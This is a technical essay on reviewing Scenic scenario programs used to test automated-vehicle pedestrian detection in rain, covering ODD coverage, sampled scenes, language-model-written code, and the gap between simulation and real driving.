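| ISO 34503 heading | What P-1 contains | What is missing |
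|---|---|---|
| Drivable area geometry | One long, straight road, from the map | A reason for leaving out bends and hills |
| Junctions | None | A written exclusion or a second map |
| Rainfall | A range, in lines 9 and 13 | A rainfall rate for each value of r |
| Particulates | None | A written exclusion of fog |
| Illumination | A high sun, from the weather code | Low sun |
| Traffic agents | One pedestrian who stands still, in line 12 | Pedestrians who walk, and other traffic |
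| Subject vehicle | A speed from the driving library | A speed range that somebody chose |

Low sun is the most serious gap here, because the ODD includes every morning and evening. The reviewer should accept a fixed value only if someone has recorded the reason for it, since an imported default looks the same as a deliberate choice. If P-1 excludes junctions, the reviewer should check that another requirement tests the camera there, because otherwise the exclusion only hides the gap.

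Tools can automate part of this work. ASAM's *OpenODD* 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, defines a common data model for ODDs, with rules that include or exclude conditions. Engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in YAML or in OpenSCENARIO DSL, and convert it between these formats. A safety engineer could therefore edit the spreadsheet while a tool compares the same ODD with the scenarios. If the scenarios are written in Scenic, someone still has to record which program variable stands for which ODD attribute. For teams writing their first ODD, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* gives practical guidance and further examples for ISO 34503.

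The trace can reveal only which items on the ODD's list are missing from the program. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a car meets where it is deployed. The table would not show that the program omits pedestrians in dark clothing, because line 12 already satisfies "traffic agents" and no heading mentions clothes. The trace may also miss a dirty lens, because it is a condition of the vehicle rather than its surroundings, and ISO covers vehicle-internal conditions only in an informative annex.

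### Permissive and restrictive definitions

The result of the trace also depends on how the ODD treats a condition it doesn't mention. A permissive ODD includes everything except what it explicitly excludes, while a restrictive ODD includes only what it explicitly lists. Suppose an ODD doesn't mention low sun. If the ODD is permissive, it includes low sun, so the tester has to add low sun to the program. If the ODD is restrictive, the program is complete without low sun, but the manufacturer has designed the car to drive only when the sun is higher.

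A Scenic program is restrictive because a condition can occur only if the code or a library generates it. A reviewer cannot finish tracing a permissive ODD to the program, because the ODD includes an unlimited number of conditions. A restrictive ODD is better for a review because it gives the reviewer a finite list, but it is justified only if the car recognises when it has left the ODD and responds safely. If the car keeps driving into a low sun, it needs a requirement for low sun even if its ODD does not include that condition.

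*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) presents a restrictive operational design domain (ODD) template written in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. The template uses the ISO 34503 headings and attaches checks to many of the values. For example, one part allows speed limits up to 30, and entering 31 stopped the software with an error message. The direction of travel has no default, so anyone who creates an ODD from the template has to choose between driving on the left and on the right.

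Lane width defaults to 2.7 metres, so a team that never thinks about lanes will get that value. Skoglund and colleagues regard defaults as an advantage because they let program authors concentrate on what matters. Defaults are also a risk for a reviewer, because they can put a condition in the ODD that nobody considered. It would be safer to give the sun's height and the pedestrian's age no default, so that an author who forgets them gets an error.

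Skoglund and colleagues can turn the finished ODD into a tree diagram for people who don't read code, but they consider their goal of human readability only partly met. The Pkl code does not refer directly to the ISO taxonomy, so somebody has to translate between the two without changing meanings. They also warn that the template may contain errors or lack elements, and a range check that catches a speed limit of 31 will not catch a heading missing from the template.

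### Inspecting sampled scenes

Besides tracing the program's text, the reviewer should sample scenes to see what the program produces. Sampling doesn't require simulating any driving, so at the speed Ito and Azumi measured, drawing 10,000 scenes takes less than 17 minutes. The reviewer should draw one set from the complete program and another with the `require` statements removed, then plot each factor in both sets. In P-1, the comparison would show that the `require` statements reduce the share of scenes with heavy rain from half to about a third. Scenic also returns the number of attempts each scene took, which gives the share of rejected draws. If that share is high, removing one `require` statement at a time will show which of them is responsible.

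Plots of single factors do not show which values occur together, so the reviewer should also count how often each pair of values occurs. Ten factors with four classes each form 45 pairs with 16 combinations per pair, which gives 720 counts. A full table of all ten factors would have more than a million cells. If a combination never appears in 10,000 scenes, its probability is below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The reviewer has to look for the cause in the code, because the count does not show whether the combination is impossible or just very rare, and the difference matters for a worst-case requirement.

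Pairs can also hide a missing combination of three factors. Imagine a program that generates only these four kinds of scene:

| Clothing | Rain | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Near |
| Light | Heavy | Far |
| Dark | Light | Far |
| Dark | Heavy | Near |

The program generates dark clothing with heavy rain, heavy rain with a distant pedestrian, and a distant pedestrian with dark clothing. The combination of all three is probably the hardest case for the camera, but the program never generates it. The reviewer should count such dangerous triples individually.

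*Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) describes a tool that does this kind of counting on recorded runs. An engineer arranges features such as weather and road type in a tree and attaches a logical formula to each branch. For example, a run counts as "pedestrian crossed" if at some moment a pedestrian is in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. Each valid combination of branches is a class, and the tool reports how many classes the runs contain.

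They tried it on 100 five-minute CARLA simulations, each with 200 cars and 30 pedestrians. They treated each car in turn as the vehicle under test and cut its drive into sections of road, which produced 113,767 segments.

| Features in the tree | Classes found | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, traffic density and time of day | 41 | 42 |
| Features chosen for pedestrians | 76 | 84 |
| All features | 1,338 | 5,040 |

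In the full tree, 3,702 classes have no segments. Some of these classes may be impossible, and the list is too long to be very informative, so the tool also lists pairs of features that never occur together. A reviewer can count the same way before running any simulation, as long as the features are fixed when the scene is sampled.

The score of 41 out of 42 depends on which conditions the tree includes. Its 42 classes combine seven kinds of weather, three traffic densities and two times of day, noon and sunset. The tree has no branch for night, so the score would be the same whether or not the simulations included any driving in the dark.

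Reviewers should also look at pictures of scenes sampled from the program. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, point out that a valid scenario file can still describe two vehicles driving through each other or leave out important details, and they recommend visual inspection to find such faults. If 5% of scenes contain a child, 100 random pictures have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. The pictures should come from the simulator that will run the test, so that they show the same figures and lighting as the camera images in the test.

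Suppose all 40 figures in P-1's frozen list wear pale or bright colours. The reviewer could discover from pictures that dark clothing is missing, but an absence is hard to notice in random scenes, so the reviewer should view each figure once, side by side. The omission matters a great deal for a system that uses a camera and hardly at all for one that uses radar. De Gelder and colleagues make a similar point about the colour of the car in front, which a scenario has to describe only if the system's response depends on it.

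Samples do not show whether the proportions are realistic. To judge that, the reviewer needs recordings of real driving. Samples also do little to reveal a factor that the reviewer hasn't thought of. For example, all the pictures from P-1 would show a view through a clean lens, and few people would notice that none showed a view through a dirty one.

### Setting coverage goals independently

ISO requires a comparison of the test scenarios with the operational design domain (ODD) to analyse coverage. This comparison is of little use if the program's author also sets the coverage goals, because someone who forgot to include a dirty lens in the program will probably leave it out of the goals too. The same problem applies to `cover` directives in a scenario file. A second person should list the factors to be covered before reading the program.

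The number of kilometres driven or scenes simulated makes a poor goal. de Gelder and colleagues cite two conditions for a usable coverage measure, that it be a percentage and that testers can realistically reach 100%. Kilometres have no upper limit, and testers can't express the failures found as a share of all failures without knowing the total. A percentage can still mislead if, like one measure in their review, it is calculated for each continuous parameter separately rather than for combinations. P-1 would score very well on that measure because it reaches every distance from 10 to 50 metres and every value of r, even though it never puts a distant pedestrian in the heaviest rain.

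The situation-coverage method by Shahbeigi and colleagues is a good source of factors for an independent list because it starts from what can go wrong with a camera instead of from the road. Their table contains 22 factors in five groups, from misaligned parts to interference from other electronics, and each factor has two or three states. The factor "Chemicals / contaminants" would lead the reviewer of P-1 to the dirty lens. The team also records dependencies between factors so that it can remove combinations that make no sense. The remaining combinations form the rows of a grid, which supply the operating contexts for the team's requirements.

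| Group | Combinations before removal | Rows in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | 72 | 72 |
| Change over time | 36 | 36 |
| Usage | 144 | 108 |
| Environment | 12 | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | 24 | 24 |

The middle column gives the product of the numbers of states in the team's table, and it shows that the dependencies removed rows from only one group. The five grids have only 252 rows altogether because each combines factors from a single group. Crossing all five would give about 81 million rows. As a result, no row covers a low sun shining on a dirty lens, which combines contaminants from the usage group with a saturated sensor from the environment group.

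The method has other gaps that matter for P-1. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave out faults that only slow the camera down or make it lose frames, because these do not change an image's content. But P-1 counts misses over five consecutive frames, so a camera that loses frames could fail it. The underlying list also omits surface reflections that produce ghost images, which a wet road might cause. The method's value is still unproven. The paper is a position paper with one case study, an illustrative requirement for a pedestrian crossing. Its expert judgements are assumed, and the team reports no test results.

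A small calculation shows how much an independent list can change the verdict. Suppose the second person's list has five factors with two values each: rain (light or heavy), distance (near or far), sun (high or low), lens (clean or dirty) and clothing (light or dark). Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations, which makes 40. P-1 varies only rain and distance, so it reaches all four combinations of those two. It reaches two for each of the six pairs that include one of them, and one for each of the three remaining pairs. That makes

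4 + 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 19,

or 47.5% of the total. Measured against its own two factors, the same program would have scored 100%.

Two independent lists can also give a rough estimate of how many factors both people missed. If one person lists 12 factors, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one factor is probably still missing. This is probably an underestimate, because people with similar training tend to forget the same things. Even a program that covers every factor on both lists could omit an important one that neither person knew about.

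### Programs written by language models

The reviewer should also find out how the program was written. Language models can now produce Scenic code from an English description in minutes, but that code may run without errors and still describe the wrong scene.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on this task. They collected 146 Scenic programs with English descriptions and set aside 30 for testing: ten easy, ten medium and ten hard. They also tried 14 ways of prompting the models. None of GPT-4o's programs compiled when it received only the task, but 87% compiled when the prompt added reasoning steps, documentation and three similar examples.

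To score the text of a program, the team used edit similarity, which is

1 − (single-character edits needed to reach the reference program) / (length of the longer program).

Their EDIT-COMP score is the harmonic mean of this and the share of programs that compiled. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models, each with its best prompt.

| Model | Programs that compile | Programs that produce a simulation | EDIT-COMP |
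|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 70% | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 83% | 77% | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 90% | 83% | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 53% | 66.5 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 67% | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 42.4 |

Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the highest share of programs that ran, but its simulations often left out key elements of the description or added things nobody had requested. Compiling proves very little, since even a file containing only comments compiles, as Bauerfeind and colleagues note.

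Eleven researchers with automotive experience then rated simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o scored best of the five, with 52.8 out of 100, while the human-checked reference programs scored 93.8. Together, the five models earned 337 of 500 possible points on easy scenarios and 120 on hard ones.

The automatic scores correlated fairly well with the experts' ratings for whole models, although five models is a small sample. For individual programs, the correlation was at most about 0.35, so the scores are of little use to a reviewer who has to approve one particular program. In the pedestrian example, if an author wrote `3*r` on line 13 instead of the reference's `30*r`, the edit similarity would stay above 0.99, but the share of scenes with distant pedestrians in heavy rain would rise from 1.7% to 23%.

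Later systems do better on harder descriptions. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests software on 123 scenarios from UN vehicle regulations, US crash data and a CARLA benchmark. The software splits a description into parts, such as road layout and other road users, and writes the code for each part in turn. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76.4% of the programs ran, compared with 16% for the method by Bauerfeind and colleagues using the same model and descriptions. A human evaluator compared the *Chat2Scenic* programs that ran with their descriptions and scored their accuracy at 76.1% on average, giving an overall score of about 58% (0.764 × 0.761). Accuracy was lowest, also 58%, for moving road users, the part a pedestrian test most depends on.

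The defaults in Chat2Scenic deserve a reviewer's attention. The software uses them when it is not confident that it has found the map, weather or car model in the description. The default weather is clear noon, so a user who describes a pedestrian "against the light" could get a valid program with the sun overhead and no error message.

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, restricted the model more tightly. GPT-4o mini reads a crash report and fills in a structured form, and fixed templates turn the form into Scenic code. Compared with human-written references, the forms were 100% accurate for the environment and the road and 98% accurate for the road users' movements. Limiting the vocabulary prevents many errors, but it also removes details that the vocabulary cannot express. For example, the form offers only daytime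 and nighttime, and the templates turn "daytime" into noon, so a crash caused by a low sun could be recorded correctly as daytime and still be simulated at noon.

Newer models have surpassed the ones used in these experiments, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the faults are still worth looking for. *ScenicRules* reports that the errors remaining in its model-written programs mostly involved complicated positions and behaviour, so the reviewer should read the placement lines and interrupt conditions first. The record for each program should include the model, the prompt and every default the software filled in. The model that wrote the program should not also write the coverage goals.

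A useful check is to have someone who has not seen the original description write down what the code and the sampled scenes show. If they describe a bright midday and the original describes an evening, the program is wrong. This check also works for programs written by people. When Bauerfeind and colleagues built their collection, they found that many programs in an earlier public data set did not match their descriptions.

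### Can reviewers read the code?

For a reader who knows Scenic, a small program is easier to review than prose because, as supporters of scenario programs argue, code has only one meaning. But only five of the eleven experts in the study by Bauerfeind and colleagues had used the language, although all of them had done automotive research. A road-safety official is even less likely to know that `ahead of` measures from the front of the car, or that a distance limit can change the weather in the generated scenes. Such a reader may approve an assumption in code that they would have questioned in English.

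No published study appears to have tested whether reviewers find more missing conditions in a scenario program than in a written requirement. The eleven experts rated finished simulations with the correct one beside them, which is much easier than noticing that something is absent. Researchers could compare the two formats with a simple experiment in which they remove known factors from a requirement, give half the reviewers the prose and the other half the program with its samples, and count the omissions each group finds.

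For now, the best argument for stating assumptions in a program rather than in prose is that a computer can run the program. It can generate 10,000 scenes and a table of the condition pairs missing from them, and an official who has never programmed can examine both. Someone on the review team still has to read the code, because reviewers can rarely tell from samples why a condition is missing, and a rare condition may not appear in the samples at all. A program that no reviewer can read should not define a requirement, even if its scenes look good.

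### A checklist for reviewers

| Check | Query the program if |
|---|---|
| Compare every ODD attribute with the code | An attribute has no line, no chosen value and no written exclusion |
| Read the reason for each fixed value | The value is a default that nobody chose |
| Follow up each exclusion | The car will meet the condition and no other requirement covers it |
| Establish whether the ODD is permissive or restrictive | Nobody can say how it treats a condition it doesn't mention |
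| Draw 10,000 scenes with and without the `require` statements | A factor's distribution changes and nobody intended it |
| Calculate the share of rejected draws | The share is high and the author cannot explain it |
| Count pairs of factors, and the most dangerous triples | A realistic combination never occurs |
| View 100 random scenes, and every pedestrian figure once | The pictures do not match the written description |
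| Obtain a list of factors from someone who has not read the program | The program never varies a factor on the list |
| Add faults of the camera itself, such as a dirty lens | The requirement neither includes nor excludes them |
| Record who or what wrote the program | A language model wrote it and nobody has listed the defaults it used |
| Have someone describe the program without seeing the original description | The two descriptions differ |
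| Name a reviewer who can read the code | There isn't one |

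## Checking a program against real driving

A desk review compares a program with documents, lists and other people's judgement. Recordings from real cars can reveal situations that none of these mention, and tests with real cars can show whether failures found in simulation also happen outside it. A team needs both recordings and tests, because the program and the simulator can each be wrong. A program might include every situation on the road while its simulator renders rain too badly for the results to be useful. If the program includes no children, even a perfect simulator won't show how the car responds to them.

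### Matching an image to a program

Several public data sets contain camera images from real drives, with labels that give the position, heading and type of each road user nearby. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) presented an algorithm that decides whether such a label matches a Scenic program. They wanted to find real images of scenes in which a detector had failed in simulation. They count a label as a match if the program could have generated it, meaning that the label is in the program's support.

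The algorithm has to pair each object in the program with a different object in the image, and a full set of pairs is called an object correspondence. In the pedestrian example, `ego` is the car carrying the camera, but `ped` could be any pedestrian in view. For each correspondence, the algorithm works through the program in order of dependency. It checks that the car's recorded position is on the road, substitutes that position into the program, and checks the car's heading. It then moves on to the pedestrian, whose position depends on the car's position and heading.

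Each check is a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. An SMT solver, which determines whether any values satisfy such constraints, looks for values of the random choices that the label doesn't record. If the pedestrian is 32 metres ahead of the bumper, d = 32 works because it lies between 10 and 50. The algorithm checks the `require` statements last. If any check fails, it tries another pairing, and it reports no match if every pairing fails.

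The pedestrian program would match hardly any real image. Line 12 puts the pedestrian exactly on the car's centreline, and the driving library makes the car exactly parallel to the road, so a real pedestrian half a metre to the left is outside the program's support. Kim and colleagues wrote some leeway into their programs, one of which lets a car ahead stand up to a metre to either side and turn by up to 15 degrees. A reviewer who needs such leeway to get a match should ask for it in the test program too, because a test that only places pedestrians straight ahead of the camera is an easy one.

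Line 13 is also a problem because it compares d, which fixes the pedestrian's position, with r, and the algorithm assumes that no `require` statement shares hidden random choices with an object's features. An engineer would have to rewrite the line in terms of the recorded distance and rain, but the labels in the experiment did not include rain.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 700 images from Boston in the nuScenes data set, each with at most four objects. Three people searched the same images for five situations, such as a pedestrian in a junction, and the researchers kept the 49 matches on which all three agreed. The algorithm found all 49 and 20 more. Twelve of the extra images were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight came from label errors, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who was labelled as being in the junction.

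### Matching a whole recording

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to recordings, represented as series of labels that also state what each road user is doing at every step, such as following a lane, changing lane or standing still. For a recording to match, its first scene must be in the program's support, and the program must allow every later action in the recorded circumstances.

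The algorithm turns each behaviour in the program into a state machine, a diagram of possible actions with conditions for switching between them. In one example, a car follows its lane until it comes within a set distance of a stationary car, and then changes lane. The distance is chosen at random between 1 and 15 metres. The recording has five steps.

| Gap to the stationary car | What the program allows | What the label says |
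|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Following the lane | Following the lane |
| 14 m | Either | Following the lane |
| 10 m | Either | Changing lane |
| 6 m | Either | Changing lane |
| 1.4 m | Either | Following the lane |

At 14 metres, the program allows both actions because the random distance could be above or below 14. At each step the algorithm keeps only the states that match the label, and it rejects the recording if either car has no states left. If the two cars were paired the wrong way round, the algorithm would reject this recording at once, because the program never lets the moving car stand still.

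The method handles only part of Scenic. It does not allow programs to store values in variables, so an engineer would have to rewrite the pedestrian program, which stores d and r. For the same reason, the method cannot handle a program that draws a driver's braking distance once and uses that value for the whole run.

The accuracy test used four situations with five nuScenes videos each. The researchers compared the algorithm with two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and required the models to identify the right road users and give the right verdict.

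| Situation | Algorithm | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car changes lane to avoid a stationary car | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Car waits for oncoming traffic, then turns left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Car passes a pedestrian walking in its lane | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Car yields, then turns right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The algorithm got 16 of 20 videos right and GPT-4o got 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o and the Claude model tested are both long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The algorithm's advantage in speed is clearer. It took about 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 6 seconds for Claude and 41 for GPT-4o.

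Kim and colleagues traced the algorithm's four errors to the action labels that a separate neural network had predicted for each road user. In one video, the label changed from "left turn" to "right turn" while the car was turning left. The algorithm is provably correct for the labels it receives, so better labels are the obvious way to improve it.

Search time grew roughly linearly with the recording's length but exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects there are up to 40,320 pairings, and the search reached its 10-second limit. A longer limit would help a little. The pedestrian program would avoid this problem because the car with the camera is known and only the pedestrian needs pairing. A program with four unidentified cars is much harder to match on a busy street, because 20 recorded cars give 116,280 pairings.

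### Counting the recordings that no program matches

Kim and colleagues start with a program and look for recordings that match it. A reviewer can instead start with recordings from the ODD, run every test program against each one, and watch the recordings that match no program. Some will have label errors and some will lie outside the ODD. The rest show situations that the programs leave out, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle along the lane.

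To count omissions, the reviewer should require the whole clip to match the program. The algorithm otherwise accepts a recording if any stretch of a chosen length matches. That suits a search for examples, but a clip could match on its uneventful first half even if a child ran into the road in the second. The reviewer should also remove the test car's own behaviour from the program, since the recorded driver will not have braked exactly as line 6 prescribes.

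If all n clips match, the bound for a test without failures applies here too. At 95% confidence, the unmatched share is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 independent clips, this limit is just under 0.1%. If 12 of the 3,000 fail to match, the observed share is 0.4% and the upper bound is about 0.65%.

For a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day, a 0.1% rate could mean 1,000 uncovered situations daily. The bound also requires independent clips, and clips from one drive share the same streets, weather and driver. If 3,000 clips come from only 30 drives, the cautious choice is to treat each drive as one observation. If none of the 30 drives contains an unmatched clip, the upper bound is 9.5% of drives. The bound applies only to driving like that in the sample, so recordings from Boston in summer don't show whether a program is adequate for use in Oslo.

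When an error in the labels produces a false match, it hides an omission, because nobody watches the matched clips. A false mismatch only takes the reviewer a minute to watch. In the test with images, eight of the 69 matches were false, so the reviewer should also watch a random sample of the matched clips.

### Why match rates overstate coverage

A match depends on whether the program can produce a scene, however rarely it does so. The pedestrian program puts a distant pedestrian in heavy rain in only 1.7% of its scenes. If such scenes made up 20% of the recordings, many of them could still match, and the match rate would not show that the test rarely includes them. A supplier could also raise the match rate by widening every range and giving the added values a tiny probability, which would barely affect an average score. The reviewer therefore also has to compare proportions, using the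 methods for estimating distributions from data. In 2021, Kim and colleagues left queries that account for likelihood to future work.

The algorithm also ignores everything the program leaves out. This makes sense in a search, because someone looking for two cars at a junction doesn't mind a third car nearby, but it is a serious flaw when counting coverage. A program with one car and one pedestrian matches a crowded street with 20 vans, provided that one pedestrian stands in a permitted place, even if the vans hide that pedestrian from the camera. The algorithm likewise ignores features missing from the labels or the program, so a clip filmed through a dirty lens matches as if the lens were clean.

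Kim and colleagues note that a small change to the 2021 algorithm would make it require an exact match, with no extra objects. That is too strict for most streets, where a parked car 80 metres away would be enough to reject a clip. A compromise is to forbid only extra objects that could affect the result, such as anything between the camera and the pedestrian, or a second pedestrian within 50 metres. Reporting the loose, intermediate and exact match rates together would be sensible. If 98% of clips match loosely and 15% match under the intermediate rule, the program omits most of what surrounds pedestrians on real roads.

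Recordings are almost no help in checking assumptions about attacks. Few recordings include a poster designed to fool a detector, and the labels for such a clip would probably omit the poster, so the clip would match the program as an ordinary street scene. A high match rate is therefore no evidence that a threat assumption such as P-2 is complete.

### The 2020 track study

Matching is one way to check whether simulated failures also happen in reality. If the detector misses pedestrians in some simulated scenes, the reviewer can search for real images that match those scenes and run the detector on them. Kim and colleagues proposed this in 2021, but their experiments tested only the search. The approach suits a detector that judges single images. A fixed recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, because braking would have changed the later images.

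A test track avoids that limitation. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* reported what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to run tests from a formal scenario language on a real vehicle and measure how the results differed from simulation. The team used a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a test site in California. They built a detailed copy of the site in a simulator and wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The team counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

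About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but resembled failures, and two that had passed comfortably. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setup took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
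|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs that had failed in simulation failed again, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of those that had passed in simulation passed again. The simulator was clearly informative, but the figures are rough because there were so few runs. The 95% intervals are about 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to nearly 100% for the passes.

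The 93.3% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because simulated passes are so much more common than simulated failures. Let s be the share of runs that fail in simulation, a the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, and b the share of simulated failures that recur. The real failure rate is

(1 − s) · a + s · b.

With the study's figures, this is 0.98 × 1/15 + 0.02 × 5/8 ≈ 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated rate. More than four-fifths of the real failures would come from scenes that were safe in simulation. The estimate is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs in the "safe" row, including the one unsafe run, came from cases chosen for their resemblance to failures. But it explains why a manufacturer should worry more about a than about b.

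The track runs varied widely. In five runs of one case, the smallest gap between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this effect, the team simulated four of the track runs five times each, using their actual timings. They compared paths by their largest deviation in position or time. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and from one another by about 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

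The study provides little evidence about cameras in rain. Apollo's detection relied on a laser scanner, the researchers did not vary the weather, and only one of the six unsafe runs involved a failure to detect the pedestrian, although that was the run with the collision. Of the other five, the researchers attributed four to planning, mostly because Apollo kept switching between yielding and going ahead, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

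### What later comparisons found

More recent work has tested perception directly, mostly on a small scale. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* backed up more than 10,000 simulated scenarios with a limited set of tests on a real vehicle. Perception also got worse on the real vehicle, as the researchers expected from the simulations. That agreement is encouraging, but it does not establish how often an individual verdict would change between simulation and reality.

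In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track and software adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data. One driving system steered directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and then planned a path. The table gives the number of failed runs.

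| System and track | Reality | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator raised false alarms in the first row and missed every real failure in the other two. On an easier track, and with the depth sensor in the unfamiliar room, every run succeeded in all three settings, so the results differed only where one of the settings was hard for the system. The researchers then gave the second system's planner the obstacles' true positions. The system completed all eight runs in reality and all eight in simulation, so perception errors had caused the real failures, and the simulated sensor had not reproduced those errors.

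These results come from only a few runs with a toy-sized car, but they cast doubt on a requirement like P-1, which tests perception in this kind of simulator. Mixed reality looks like a promising substitute. A tester could film a real wet road and add a virtual pedestrian, so the road, light and lens would be real. The rain in front of the pedestrian would still be artificial, though, and at 40 metres in a downpour it may determine whether the camera detects them.

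No one has yet published the share of simulated passes that fail with a real camera in real rain, which is the figure P-1 needs. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) examined 235 studies that measure or try to reduce differences between simulation and reality. About three-quarters try to reduce them, often by making images or traffic more realistic. Only eight report a pass/fail or disengagement rate, and 80% release no code or data. More realistic images do not necessarily make simulated and physical results agree more often, because a visible flaw may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a tiny delay near a braking threshold can reverse the result. The researchers call for shared sets of paired simulated and physical runs, with the full table of agreements and disagreements.

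Official guidance also supports physical checks but sets no numerical standard for them. According to the 2026 survey, guidelines from UNECE, the UN body behind many vehicle regulations, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP's virtual testing protocol includes physical checks, but it allows idealised perception, so a good result under it does not show that a camera works.

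P-1 could include its own paired test. The tester would draw scenes at random from those the detector passes in simulation and stage them on a track. Even if the detector passed every simulated run, it would meet the 98% threshold in reality only if at most 2% of those passes failed there. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 149 failure-free track runs in each of the four regions, or 596 in total. At the pace of the 2020 study, a crew of eight would need about 12 working days, plus time to set up and arrange heavy rain. That is a lot of work for a research group but a modest amount for a manufacturer about to sell the car.

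### Checking a model against a new environment

A comparison on one track may not hold in another city. ScenicProver's bounds apply only to the simulated car and do not address this problem, whereas the two-part guarantee from Peper and colleagues includes the chance that an old model fits the new environment.

The method divides the system's possible states into small tiles. For the camera, one tile might be "pedestrian 30 to 40 metres ahead, car at 40 to 45 km/h". In each tile, the engineers record what the perception system reports and count how often each kind of error occurs. They put a Clopper-Pearson interval around every frequency, for example a 1% to 5% chance of missing the pedestrian. The known control software and physics determine which tiles the system can move to after each report.

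The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each step between states has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A model checker, a program that analyses such models exhaustively, then calculates the lowest chance of success that these ranges allow, 1 − β.

The engineers collect fresh data in the new environment. They start by regarding all error rates as equally plausible, update this belief with the new counts, and draw many possible sets of rates from the updated belief. For each tile, the share of these sets that falls inside the old intervals is the estimated chance that the model still applies. The guarantee then pairs 1 − γ, the chance that the whole model fits, with 1 − β.

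In an invented example, a tile has two outcomes, "detected" and "missed", and the old interval for the miss rate is 1% to 5%. If the camera misses the pedestrian in 4 of 200 independent new images, the chance that the true rate lies in that interval is about 92%. With 16 misses, the chance drops to about 2%, and the old safety figure no longer applies.

This check can catch omissions that matching cannot. A recording's labels may not include a dirty lens or dark clothing, but if either is common in the new city and makes the camera miss more people, the error counts will rise. The engineers would then know that something had changed, but not the cause.

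Peper and colleagues tried the check on a simulated agent heading for a waypoint. In four environments like the original, the estimated chance that the model applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large bias in the agent's position estimates, it was zero, and the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers left out smaller biases because they could not say for certain whether those environments lay outside the model. A manufacturer would notice a success rate of 50% without a statistical check, so the method would be most valuable for the small shifts that the test excluded.

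The guarantees were also loose. The agent always succeeded in the original environment, but the model checker could guarantee only a 58% chance of success. The reported chances don't support the two-part guarantee as it stands, because they are medians over all tiles. Half the tiles could fit worse, including the most dangerous ones. The researchers chose the median because tiles with little data pull the minimum down, but their formal guarantee is for the more conservative minimum. The whole model applies only if every tile fits. If 100 tiles each had an independent 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be only 37%.

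The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. The second test, a simulated car climbing a hill, had only two state variables but needed 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. Adding rain, light and clothing, with four classes each, would multiply the number of tiles by 64. For the camera, applying the check to the four regions in P-1 would be more practical, since a few thousand independent new images could show whether the miss rate there had moved outside its old range.

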